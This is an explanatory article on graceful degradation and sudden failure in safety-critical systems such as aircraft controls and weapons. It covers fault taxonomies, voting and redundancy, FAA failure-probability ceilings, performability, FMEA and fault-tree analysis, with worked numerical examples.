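# Graceful degradation and sudden failure in safety-critical communications, guidance and control

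## What safety-critical systems are and how their parts fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Examples in the US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) include aircraft flight controls, missile guidance, train brakes, emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors and emergency call handling. None of these systems is perfectly safe. Engineers aim for a level of risk that society will tolerate, which depends on how the system is used. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft is different in airline service than in a military role.

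A system that loses function in small steps, with a warning at each, gives a pilot or a backup time to respond. Engineers call this graceful degradation. A system can also work almost perfectly up to some point and then lose nearly everything at once.

An uncrewed aircraft that gets its orders by radio depends on communications, guidance and control, and a guided missile has much the same parts. Communications carries orders to the aircraft and its reports back. Guidance works out where the aircraft is and which path to follow to its destination, though many engineers treat finding the position as a separate function, navigation. Control moves the rudder, elevators and other surfaces to keep the aircraft on that path. Trouble in any of the three can bring the aircraft down, and designers build in spare radio links, computers, sensors and actuators (the motors that move the surfaces), according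 to the survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025).

### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because a fault can exist without causing an error, and an error without causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

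Suppose a memory cell in the aircraft's navigation computer is stuck at 1, which is a fault. The cell represents 256 metres in the binary number that stores the altitude. While the aircraft cruises at 300 metres, the cell should hold 1 anyway, so the fault is dormant and the stored altitude is correct. The aircraft then receives an order to descend to 200 metres. When it drops below 256 metres, the cell should change to 0 but can't, so the stored altitude jumps from 256 to 511. The fault is now active, and the wrong altitude is an error. Once the navigation computer sends that altitude to the control computer, the navigation computer has failed.

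The control computer has no fault of its own. It receives an altitude above 200 metres and lowers the nose, and keeps lowering it because the stuck cell prevents the stored altitude from falling below 256, even at ground level. According to Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure is an external fault for any component that receives its service, and the chain starts again there.

Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite an incorrect number before anything uses it, or a comparison with a second altimeter may expose it. Fault tolerance means deliberately interrupting the chain of events between a fault and the failure of the whole aircraft.

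*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows a standard in which the error comes first and the fault is how that error appears in software. Reliability engineers often put failure before fault. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a failure is the event that ends a function and a fault is the state it leaves behind. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large airplanes, an error is a mistake by a pilot, a mechanic or a designer. Each usage works well enough within one document, but the differences cause trouble when someone compares two.

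### The ways a part can fail

A failure rate alone gives a designer too little to work with, since some failures are far easier to survive than others. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by what is wrong with the output, whether anything signals the problem and whether all receivers get the same wrong output. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the subject, uses a shorter scale. For the aircraft's altimeter, the two together suggest this order, from the easiest failure to handle to the hardest:

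1. It stops and raises a fault flag. The control computer can drop it at once and use another source.
2. It stops with no flag. Silence is still a clue, and a watchdog timer, which expects a message at regular intervals and acts when none comes, will catch it after a short delay. The designer then has to worry about a broken watchdog.
3. It sticks, and repeats its last value. Messages keep arriving, so a timer that checks only for messages does not trip. In level flight a constant altitude is also the correct one, which makes the fault hard to notice until the aircraft climbs or descends.
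4. It sends a wrong value as valid. The message is on time and in the right format, and only a second source, or a check on what is physically possible, can expose it. This is a silent failure in the sense that matters most for safety. (Avižienis and colleagues give the same phrase to a part that goes quiet, which is nearly the opposite case.)
5. It sends different values to different receivers. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure, after a puzzle about generals, one of them a traitor who sends each colleague a different message.

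Other failures include a correct altitude reading that arrives too late and a radio that transmits nonsense without pause. The checks can also fail, either by missing a real fault or by raising a false alarm.

Redundancy means having more than one independent way to do a job, and voting is how a system chooses among the answers. With three altimeters, a common method is to take the middle value. Butler explains why this works when one altimeter is wrong. If the faulty reading is the highest or the lowest, the middle value comes from a healthy unit. If the faulty reading is in the middle, it lies between two good ones and does little harm. Redundant units also need logic to manage them, and that logic can contain mistakes. Defects in that logic caused most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter.

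Byzantine failures are the hardest to handle because they can cause a vote to reject healthy parts. Suppose three control computers depend on one altimeter, which sends 200 metres to two of them and 456 to the third. The third computer works correctly but calculates a different command from the other two, so the vote marks it as broken. To prevent this, the computers have to exchange the values they received and agree on one before any of them calculates a command.

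A weak transmitter can cause a Byzantine fault if its voltage sits halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver registers a 0 and another a 1. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) reported that misconceptions persisted even about whether such faults were real, and described cases from actual systems. Computer scientists also use "Byzantine" more loosely, for any arbitrary wrong behaviour. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) applies it to processor cores at Google and Facebook that occasionally corrupt a calculation. These are far rarer than ordinary server faults, at about 0.01 percent at Google compared with a yearly failure rate of 4 percent.

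Engineers can often convert a failure that is hard to handle into one that is easier to handle. For example, two processors can run the same program in step while a comparator checks their results after each instruction. If the results disagree, the comparator cuts the output, so a processor that would have sent a wrong value stops instead. This design requires a second processor, and the aircraft loses the function more often than it would with one, because a fault in either processor shuts down the pair. The design is usually worthwhile only when something else can take over the function.

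### Random failures and design errors

Hardware fails at random. Nobody can predict when a particular altimeter will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands in service can measure how many fail per million hours. The failure rate can change with age. Disk drives, for instance, fail often when new, rarely after that, and often again as they wear out. Redundancy helps because separate units mostly fail at different times. If each of two units has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

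A design error is a mistake in the requirements, the circuit or the program. It is present in every copy from the first day, but has no effect until a particular input triggers it. If the altitude jump at 256 metres in the earlier example came from a programming error instead of a damaged memory cell, three navigation computers running the same program would all produce it at the same moment. Because their outputs would agree, voting would not detect the error, and the aircraft would fly into the ground.

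So the two kinds of fault need different remedies. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware fails independently. Identical copies do not help against a design fault that the same input always triggers; for that, they write, the channels need separate designs. Some software faults, however, depend on a rare coincidence of timing and internal state. Returning to an earlier state and trying again often gets past them, because the coincidence does not recur. Most of the faults that survive testing in large programs are of this kind, and they are very hard to find. Hardware has design errors too, and microprocessor makers keep discovering and publishing them for as long as a chip is in use.

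Regulators deal with design errors mainly by examining how the manufacturer did the work. For a simple device, the FAA accepts tests that cover everything it can do. A complex device has too many states to test, so the manufacturer follows a planned programme of reviews and checks, known as development assurance, which must be stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. This programme gives confidence that the designers found their mistakes, but it does not produce a failure rate.

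### How rare a failure has to be

Civil aviation uses rates for random failures and ties them to harm. The FAA defines a failure condition as a situation, such as "all altitude data lost", that one or more failures can cause. It classifies these conditions by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's 30,660 commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. The last column below shows how many events that much flying would produce in a year if every jet had one failure condition of the class, occurring at exactly the class's ceiling rate.

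| Class | Effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Events a year at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | 78,300 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | 783 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their tasks reliably, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ | 8 |
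| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.08 |

A catastrophic condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would therefore occur about once in thirteen years if every airplane in the world fleet were subject to it. According to the FAA, nobody should expect such a condition during the service life of all airplanes of one type. An average jet flies about 2,550 hours a year, so a thousand airplanes of one type accumulate about 77 million hours in thirty years. The chance of the condition occurring in that time is about one in thirteen, which is roughly consistent with the FAA's description.

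The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

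The figure of a hundred conditions per airplane did not come from a count. If every airplane had that many, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate, today's fleet would suffer about eight catastrophes a year from system failures alone. Boeing records 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025, or about three a year. Airplanes must therefore either have far fewer such conditions or stay well below the maximum rate on most of them.

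In addition to limiting the calculated probability of catastrophe, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. If the manufacturer cannot show that certain failures are independent of each other, the FAA treats them as one failure. A latent failure, which nothing detects when it happens, can leave an aircraft without a backup. If the backup altimeter failed three flights ago and nobody noticed, one more failure could leave the crew with no altitude reading. Manufacturers therefore have to eliminate dangerous latent failures where that is practical, and otherwise limit how long they can last.

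The probabilities are rough. Component failure rates are seldom precise, so the FAA will accept a result within a factor of three of the catastrophic ceiling, and it does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew mistakes. The ceilings are for large civil airplanes, and the authorities responsible for a missile or a military drone decide how much risk to tolerate.

A learned model is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. On the uncrewed aircraft, the learned model might be a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, trained on thousands of pictures in which people had marked the runway.

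## What counts as graceful degradation

Whether a system degrades gracefully depends on how much function it loses for a given increase in faults or stress, and on whether someone or something detects the loss in time to respond. A system can do well on both, only one, or neither.

| | Detection in time | No detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | The computer that plans a lift's journeys fails, so the lift stops at every floor. Passengers notice, and the building's manager calls a mechanic. | A drone's battery holds slightly less energy each month. Its gauge assumes a new battery and still reads 100 percent after every charge. |
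| Large loss | Two paired processors disagree, so a comparator cuts their output and raises a flag. A backup computer takes over. | A stuck memory cell adds 256 metres to an aircraft's stored altitude during a descent, and the control computer accepts the number. |

Only the lift degrades gracefully. The paired processors lose all function at once, which is tolerable because a backup exists. The altitude error is a sudden failure with no warning. The battery is the easiest case to overlook because it declines so gradually, losing perhaps a few seconds of flight time a week over years. The operator keeps planning flights of the original length until one day the battery runs out before the drone gets home, which to the operator is a sudden failure.

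How quickly a check must detect a loss depends on how soon the loss can do harm. A monthly check would be enough for the battery. An aircraft that descends at five metres a second hits the ground 51 seconds after it passes 256 metres, so a check on its altitude has to work much faster. A system's detection coverage is the fraction of failures that its checks detect in time. The NASA Office of Logic Design publishes spacecraft computer criteria, which call for malfunction detection so that the crew or ground control can recognise when they need to repair something or change procedure.

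Some definitions cover only the size of the loss. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) defines a system as degrading gracefully if component failures reduce its usefulness gradually. Its example is the lift in the table, whose drive controller stops at every floor by default but can skip some by taking the planning computer's advice on which floor to choose. If that computer fails, the lift runs more slowly but doesn't stop working, and nobody had to design a special response to the failure.

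Shelton and Koopman also propose a score. A system of n components, each either working or failed, has 2ⁿ possible combinations. They count the combinations in which the system can still do its essential job, take the base-2 logarithm and divide by n. A system that needs every component scores 0, and one that can do its essential job in every combination scores 1. By their rules, a lift serving ten floors has 124 components and scores about 0.86. Yet the failure of any one of twelve components, including the drive motor and the door sensors, puts the lift out of service. The high score comes mostly from 91 optional parts such as lights and call buttons. Shelton and Koopman also assume that a failed component stops producing output and that the rest of the system can detect this quickly. They leave out components that send plausible wrong values, so their score does not cover failures that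 are hard to detect.

### Related terms

Strict fault tolerance hides a fault completely, as a middle-value vote among three altimeters does when one of them fails. Graceful degradation concerns faults that reduce the system's performance. The tutorial *Modeling the Effect of Reliability on Performance* uses a two-processor computer to show that the same hardware can provide either. If the second processor is a standby, it can replace the first with no loss of capacity. If both work all the time, the computer survives the failure of one but slows down considerably.

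According to Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, a fault-tolerant system behaves correctly as long as the number and type of failures stay within what its designers assumed. Beyond that limit, it either stops or operates incorrectly. One software bug, bad batch of disks or power cut can disable many machines together, and keeping enough copies to survive such events costs too much. They therefore recommend complementing fault tolerance with graceful degradation for failures beyond the limit. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017), in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, start from the similar problem that, after some faults, a program cannot return to a state from which it meets its whole original specification.

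A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state after a fault, as when a train brakes to a stop. An aircraft in flight has no harmless state it can reach at once, so its flight controls need to be fail-operational, meaning they keep delivering the essential function. Both terms describe the state a system ends up in after a fault, while graceful degradation describes how it gets there. A machine that cuts its own power at the first fault can therefore be fail-safe without degrading gracefully.

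Robustness is the ability to keep working normally despite bad inputs or conditions, as when an autopilot holds course in strong gusts. A more robust system can take more stress before it begins to degrade, but even a very robust one can fail all at once. A digital radio, for example, may deliver every message as its signal weakens and then lose nearly all of them after a slight further drop.

Theorists of distributed computing use the term "graceful degradation" more narrowly. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* defines a system as degrading gracefully if it fails only in the same way as its components when too many of them fail. If the components fail by stopping, the system may also stop, but it must not return wrong values. A system that meets this definition can still lose all function, but the loss is easier to detect if its components fail by stopping.

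### Performability

Reliability analysis usually treated a system as either up or down, so engineers needed new measures for computers that degrade. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) identified four causes of crashes in such computers. One was running out of working parts, but a single fault could also cause a crash.

Beaudry's *Performance-Related Reliability Measures for Computing Systems* (1978) developed measures that combine reliability with performance, for machines that drop to a lower level of performance when a failure is detected. Meyer's history of the field in *Performability* (1992) describes one of them, the mean computation to failure, which is the average amount of work a machine does before it fails, rather than the average time.

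A machine that degrades gracefully can have the same mean computation to failure (the average amount of work done before it stops completely) as one that fails suddenly. Suppose a machine has two processors, each of which lasts 10,000 hours on average, with a constant failure rate and no repairs. The first failure comes after 5,000 hours on average, and the remaining processor lasts another 10,000. The machine therefore runs for 15,000 hours on average and does 5,000 × 2 + 10,000 × 1 = 20,000 processor-hours of work. A single processor that is twice as fast and equally reliable does the same amount of work on average, but it stops after 10,000 hours.

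Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, set out a more general measure called performability, the probability that a system performs at a given level, or within a given range of levels, over a period of use. If Y is the performance over that period and B is a set of performance levels, then Perf(B) = P(Y ∈ B). The work began with NASA aircraft control computers that could drop tasks, least critical first, as faults reduced their computing power. An airline using such a computer would want to know the chance of completing a flight with every task running and the chance of completing it with at least the critical tasks running. Meyer's "capability function" translates the condition of the hardware during the flight into what the aircraft could do.

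People often reduce performability to a single number, the expected performance over all the states a system may occupy. That number can be the same for systems that differ greatly in safety. For example, one generator that works with probability 0.9 has the same expected output as two independent generators of half the capacity that each work with probability 0.9. The probability of losing all power is 0.1 with the single generator and 0.01 with the pair.

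| | One full-size unit | Two half-size units |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of full capacity | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Probability of half capacity | 0 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Probability of no capacity | 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Expected capacity | 0.90 | 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.90 |

Splitting the generator leaves the expected capacity unchanged and makes total loss ten times less likely, but it also lowers the probability of full capacity from 0.90 to 0.81. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on what the system can do at half capacity. If half the power will get an aircraft home, two small generators give it a 0.99 chance of getting there, compared with 0.90 for one large one. If the aircraft needs full power, the two small generators are worse.

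The calculation also assumes that the system detects every failure. Suppose an undetected failure in one small generator ruins the combined supply. If the checks catch only half of such failures, the probability of total loss rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10, the same as for one large generator, and the probability of full capacity is still only 0.81. If the checks catch less than half, splitting the generator makes total loss more likely.

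### Deciding in advance what a system may lose

Calculating the probability of each performance level is of little use until someone has defined the levels. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposes a way to specify which guarantees a program must keep under which conditions. While the program can satisfy every constraint in a given set, it must meet its preferred specification. If its environment changes so that it can satisfy only some of them, a weaker specification applies, which permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated".

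Suppose several dispatchers send ambulances to emergency calls on a shared list, and each dispatcher's computer keeps its own copy of the list. Two constraints apply: every copy must show all the waiting calls, and every copy must show which calls other dispatchers have taken. If network links break, either constraint can fail.

- If both constraints hold, the most urgent call always comes first and receives one ambulance.
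- If some copies lack waiting calls, an urgent call may wait behind a less urgent one, but no call receives two ambulances.
- If some copies do not show which calls are taken, the order is right, but two ambulances may go to the same address.
- If neither constraint holds, both problems can occur, though every ambulance still goes to a real call.

Neither of the two middle specifications is stronger than the other, so the four form a lattice rather than a single ranking from strongest to weakest. An airliner's successively simpler control laws are closer to a single ranking. Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashes and network failures, and also to reading a value too soon after a write, conflicts over locked items and security breaches.

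A specification also prevents a system from degrading into an incoherent state. Zhou and colleagues remark that one could claim any system degrades gracefully if it does not shut down completely. If one update changes two files and the new version of one becomes unavailable, a storage system could serve the latest version it has of each, giving the user half an update. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow only states that reflect a coherent part of the system's history, and measure degradation by the number of missing updates.

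Their example is a store of program source code. The Perl package changed in January and March, the Python package changed in February and April, and the store then loses the March version of Perl. Under the strictest of their three specifications, the store returns to its February state, which loses two updates. Under a looser specification, the store keeps the April version of Python because the packages are independent, so only one update is lost. This is more graceful by their measure, but the user gets a combination of versions that never existed before.

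### Spare channels that fail unnoticed

Redundancy is a hard case for the definition because a redundant system's output may not decline gradually. Suppose three computers vote and two must agree. When one fails, the output remains perfect. When a second fails, the vote no longer works and the function is lost entirely.

The first failure removes protection against the next one. Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If all three are healthy at take-off, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million. If one has already failed without anyone noticing, the chance that another fails is about 2 in 10,000, nearly 7,000 times higher. The safety margin therefore has to count as part of the function, and the system has to report when that margin shrinks. Otherwise the margin can shrink while every indicator looks normal, as with the drone's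 battery.

*Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026) describes a better arrangement, for three sensors that protect a rotating machine from running too fast. Normally the machine stops if two of the three read above the limit. If one sensor persistently disagrees with the others, the control logic excludes it, alerts the operators and lets either remaining sensor stop the machine. The machine's users don't notice this first fault. The designers have calculated that running this way is acceptable for 24 hours, and the machine shuts down safely if nobody has made a repair by then or if a second sensor fails. The time limit is essential. Houtermans writes that without control over that time "you are simply running a broken system", and some plants leave such systems in the reduced mode for weeks or months.

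The reduced mode also needs its own tests, and Houtermans warns that engineers often skip them. The example's sample program contains the kind of mistake such tests would catch. After excluding a sensor, it still requires both remaining sensors to read above the limit, although operators get an alarm message that one is enough. If one of the two sticks at a normal speed, the machine can run too fast and the program will not stop it.

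### A weapon that should fail completely

Nuclear weapons are hard to fit into the definition for a different reason. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear components of US weapons, uses the phrase "Always/Never": a weapon must always work if the president authorises it and must never work otherwise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives limits for the "never" requirement. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

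According to Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), early nuclear weapon designers relied on soldered joints coming apart in an accident, or on a short circuit turning the weapon into a dud. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could let electricity reach the weapon's charging circuits. An accident could also resemble an intentional drop. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell from it and the parachute of one opened. None of the 32 accidents that Donnell counts caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but Donnell's slides on the same subject report that 25 of the older safety switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981.

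In modern weapons, a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. Switches called strong links control the paths through the barrier and can survive severe shock, heat and high voltage. A strong link operates only when it receives a specific pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a damaged wire is extremely unlikely to reproduce. Any other pattern makes it lock in the safe position. A weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. A person has to enter one pattern, which the weapon is not allowed to store, and the other depends on the weapon sensing the expected flight path.

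A hot enough fire will destroy any switch, so the weapon also has weak links. These are parts it needs to detonate, and designers choose them to fail early and permanently. In Donnell's example, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C), while the strong link holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C). By the time the strong link fails, the weapon can no longer detonate. Designers try to put the two side by side so that both are exposed to the same heat. The weak link's failure depends on basic properties such as a melting point, so designers do not have to predict the course of the accident.

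The weapon's ability to detonate therefore disappears in one irreversible step, by design, rather than degrading gracefully. Protection against accidental detonation, however, follows a planned order of failure and does not depend on detection. The Department of Defense requires this protection to work with or without human intervention.

The definition therefore applies to a particular function of a system, and graceful degradation is the right aim only for some functions. It suits functions that are dangerous to lose, such as control of an aircraft in flight. Where the danger is that something operates when it should not, complete and permanent failure is safer. A guided weapon in flight presents both dangers. Donnell lists as open questions whether hitting the right target is part of safety after launch, and whether a weapon that goes off course should destroy itself.

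## How failure-mode analysis works and what it assumes

Designers can plan graceful degradation only for failures they have thought of. The standard way to identify possible failures is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system part by part, ask how each part can fail, and trace the effects. The National Academies count it among the basic tools of safety engineering. Histories usually trace it to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949, and aerospace companies adopted formal methods of this kind in the 1960s. The best-known version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department cancelled it in 1998, but engineers still copy its worksheet.

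### Filling in the worksheet

The analyst starts by describing what each part does in each phase of a mission and drawing a diagram of which parts depend on which. The analyst then gives each failure mode of each part its own row in a table. The Department of Defense suggests identifying these modes by asking whether the part could operate too early, fail to operate when needed, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or give a degraded output. The row records the failure's effect on the part, on the assembly around it and on the whole system. It also records how an operator would detect the failure, what could compensate for it, and how severe the worst outcome would be.

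One example is the angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of an airplane's nose that lines up with the airflow and so measures how steeply the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Suppose an airplane has a vane on each side, and the left one drives both a stall warning and an automatic function that lowers the nose when a stall is near. The rates below are invented and add up to one vane failure per 100,000 hours.

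| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the airplane | Detection | Severity | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal (broken wire) | No angle from the left vane | No stall warning or automatic nose-lowering | Computer notices the missing signal and alerts the crew | Major | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sticks at a normal angle (ice, worn bearing) | Angle never changes | Same loss, but the crew believes both functions are working | None in steady flight | Hazardous | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
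| Reads 20 degrees too high (bent vane, bad calibration) | Wrong angle, sent as valid | False stall warning, and the automatic function pushes the nose down in normal flight | None | Catastrophic | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row's severity comes from the automatic function, since a false warning alone would be much less dangerous. If a designer adds such a function late in a project, someone has to revise the row, even though the vane is the same.

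The analyst fills in each row as if its failure were the only one in the system. But if nobody can detect the failure, the analyst must also work out what a second failure would do. The stuck vane therefore needs another entry for what happens if the right vane fails too.

A second stage, criticality analysis, ranks the rows. The Department of Defense scores each row with the formula C = βαλt, where λ is the part's failure rate, α is the fraction of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time, and β is the probability that the failure leads to the stated severity. For the high reading on a 2.5-hour flight, with β at 0.1, C = 0.1 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Test records can supply λ and α, but β is the analyst's judgement. When the crew's reaction decides whether the airplane crashes, β is largely a guess about how the crew will react.

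According to the FAA, engineers cannot practically list every way that every element of a modern microchip might fail, so they often list failures of the unit's functions instead, such as "wrong angle sent". This is less precise. They can compensate by assuming that every failure of the unit has the bad effect, which in the example would mean using the vane's full rate of 10⁻⁵ for the third row.

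### From the detection column to a requirement

"None" beside a catastrophic severity means that the design has to change. The usual remedy would be to compare the two vanes. If they differ by more than a set angle for more than a set time, the computer switches off the nose-lowering function and alerts the crew. The airplane loses one form of protection, but the pilots know it, as graceful degradation requires. With only two vanes, the computer cannot identify which is wrong, so it has to switch the function off. A third vane would let it use the middle value and keep the function on.

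In the table, the high reading occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a catastrophic condition may occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the comparator can be out of action at most one time in a thousand. That allowance covers only a broken comparator. If a working comparator could not detect a certain vane fault, that fault would be a single failure with a catastrophic result, which the FAA does not accept however rare it is. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit that corrupts the monitored signal in a way that defeats the monitor.

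The alert has to reach the crew while they and the airplane can still recover, and its meaning must be obvious. The FAA treats loss of the alert as a major failure condition unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Manufacturers also have to consider false alarms, because a comparator whose threshold is too tight would keep switching off a healthy function. Some failures need an alert even though the airplane still flies normally, for example when the crew should land early in case something else breaks.

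### Fault trees and common causes

FMEA works upwards from the parts, while a fault tree works downwards from an event that the designers want to prevent, called the top event. The analyst asks what could cause that event, then what could cause each cause, and joins the causes with gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities of rare causes roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that produces the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. If a cut set contains only one failure, that failure is a single point of failure.

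In the earlier example of three voting computers, two must survive, so the top event is "fewer than two computers left". It has three minimal cut sets, one for each pair of computers. Here each computer has a probability p = 10⁻⁴ of failing in a given hour, so each cut set contributes p² = 10⁻⁸ and the total is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, as before. The exact expression, 3p²(1 − p) + p³, gives almost the same number.

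Now suppose that 1 percent of each computer's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a coolant leak or a power fault. This adds a fourth cut set with a single member, whose probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. Independent failures still contribute about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the total is 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 34 times the previous figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

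| Design (two computers must survive) | If all failures are independent | With common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three computers, 1% common-cause | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four computers, 1% common-cause | 4.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three computers, each ten times more reliable, 1% common-cause | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three computers, 0.1% common-cause | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

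Adding a fourth computer makes the system 7,500 times safer if the computers fail independently, but only about 3 percent safer if their failures can share a cause. Separating the computers well enough to cut shared causes of failure to a tenth improves safety nearly as much as making each computer ten times more reliable.

The common-cause percentage is usually an estimate from similar equipment, because such failures are too rare to measure in a new design. The FAA has manufacturers search for the shared causes directly, in three studies:

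- Zonal safety analysis examines each area of the airplane for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and for wiring or installation that could affect several systems.
- Particular risk analysis takes outside events such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, and follows everything that each could damage at once.
- Common mode analysis checks whether supposedly independent units share a specification, a manufacturing error or a maintenance mistake.

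The FAA counts failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the coolant leak would be a single failure. If losing the computers would be catastrophic, the designers would have to remove the shared cause or contain its effects, not just add 10⁻⁶ to the total.

### Hidden failures and inspection intervals

The comparator between the two vanes can break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing visible until a vane fails. The probability that it is broken grows with the time since the last check, and is about λT for failure rate λ and interval T. Suppose the comparator fails silently at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The last column is the probability that it is broken at the end of the interval, multiplied by the 10⁻⁶ rate at which the vane reads high.

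| Comparator check | Probability that it is broken | Catastrophe rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 hours, by a mechanic | 0.4% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every 250 hours, by a mechanic | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every 10 hours, by an automatic test at power-up | 0.004% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The same hardware can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how often someone checks it. When a safety calculation relies on a special check, the FAA can make that check a mandatory maintenance task. But the FAA prefers continuous monitoring or automatic tests to inspections at long intervals. Mechanics can also make mistakes.

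The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for newly certified large airplanes, tightened the requirements for hidden failures. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the rule took effect on 24 September 2024 and is meant to reduce the risk from new technology such as fly-by-wire controls. The rule sets extra limits where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. When it is present, the rate of the other failure must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

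Both limits stop a manufacturer from using a very reliable part to make up for a weak one. The FAA illustrates them with pairs of failures that would pass if only their combined probability counted. In one pair, the hidden failure has a probability of 0.4 percent and the active failure occurs at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The product, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is below the ceiling, but the hidden failure is too likely. In another, the hidden failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, but the active one occurs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The product is even lower, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, yet the pair is still unacceptable because an airplane already carrying the hidden failure would be too likely to have a disaster.

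### Civil and military practice

Civil aircraft manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment, before the design is settled. They list the airplane's functions, ask what would happen if each one were lost or malfunctioned, and give each resulting condition a severity class. The class sets a safety target, and manufacturers must then use fault trees, FMEA and independence studies to show that the design meets it. The usual handbook is ARP4761, published by the engineering society SAE International and revised as ARP4761A in December 2023. The FAA accepts the handbook's methods but does not require them.

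The depth of the analysis depends on how severe the failure condition is. A minor condition normally needs no calculation, while a catastrophic one usually needs both calculation and engineering argument. The FAA will not accept even a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

US military programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together determine its level of risk. They must eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk. An official must then accept any remaining risk, and higher risks require more senior officials. A military programme can therefore go ahead with a risk that would exceed a civil limit if a sufficiently senior official accepts it.

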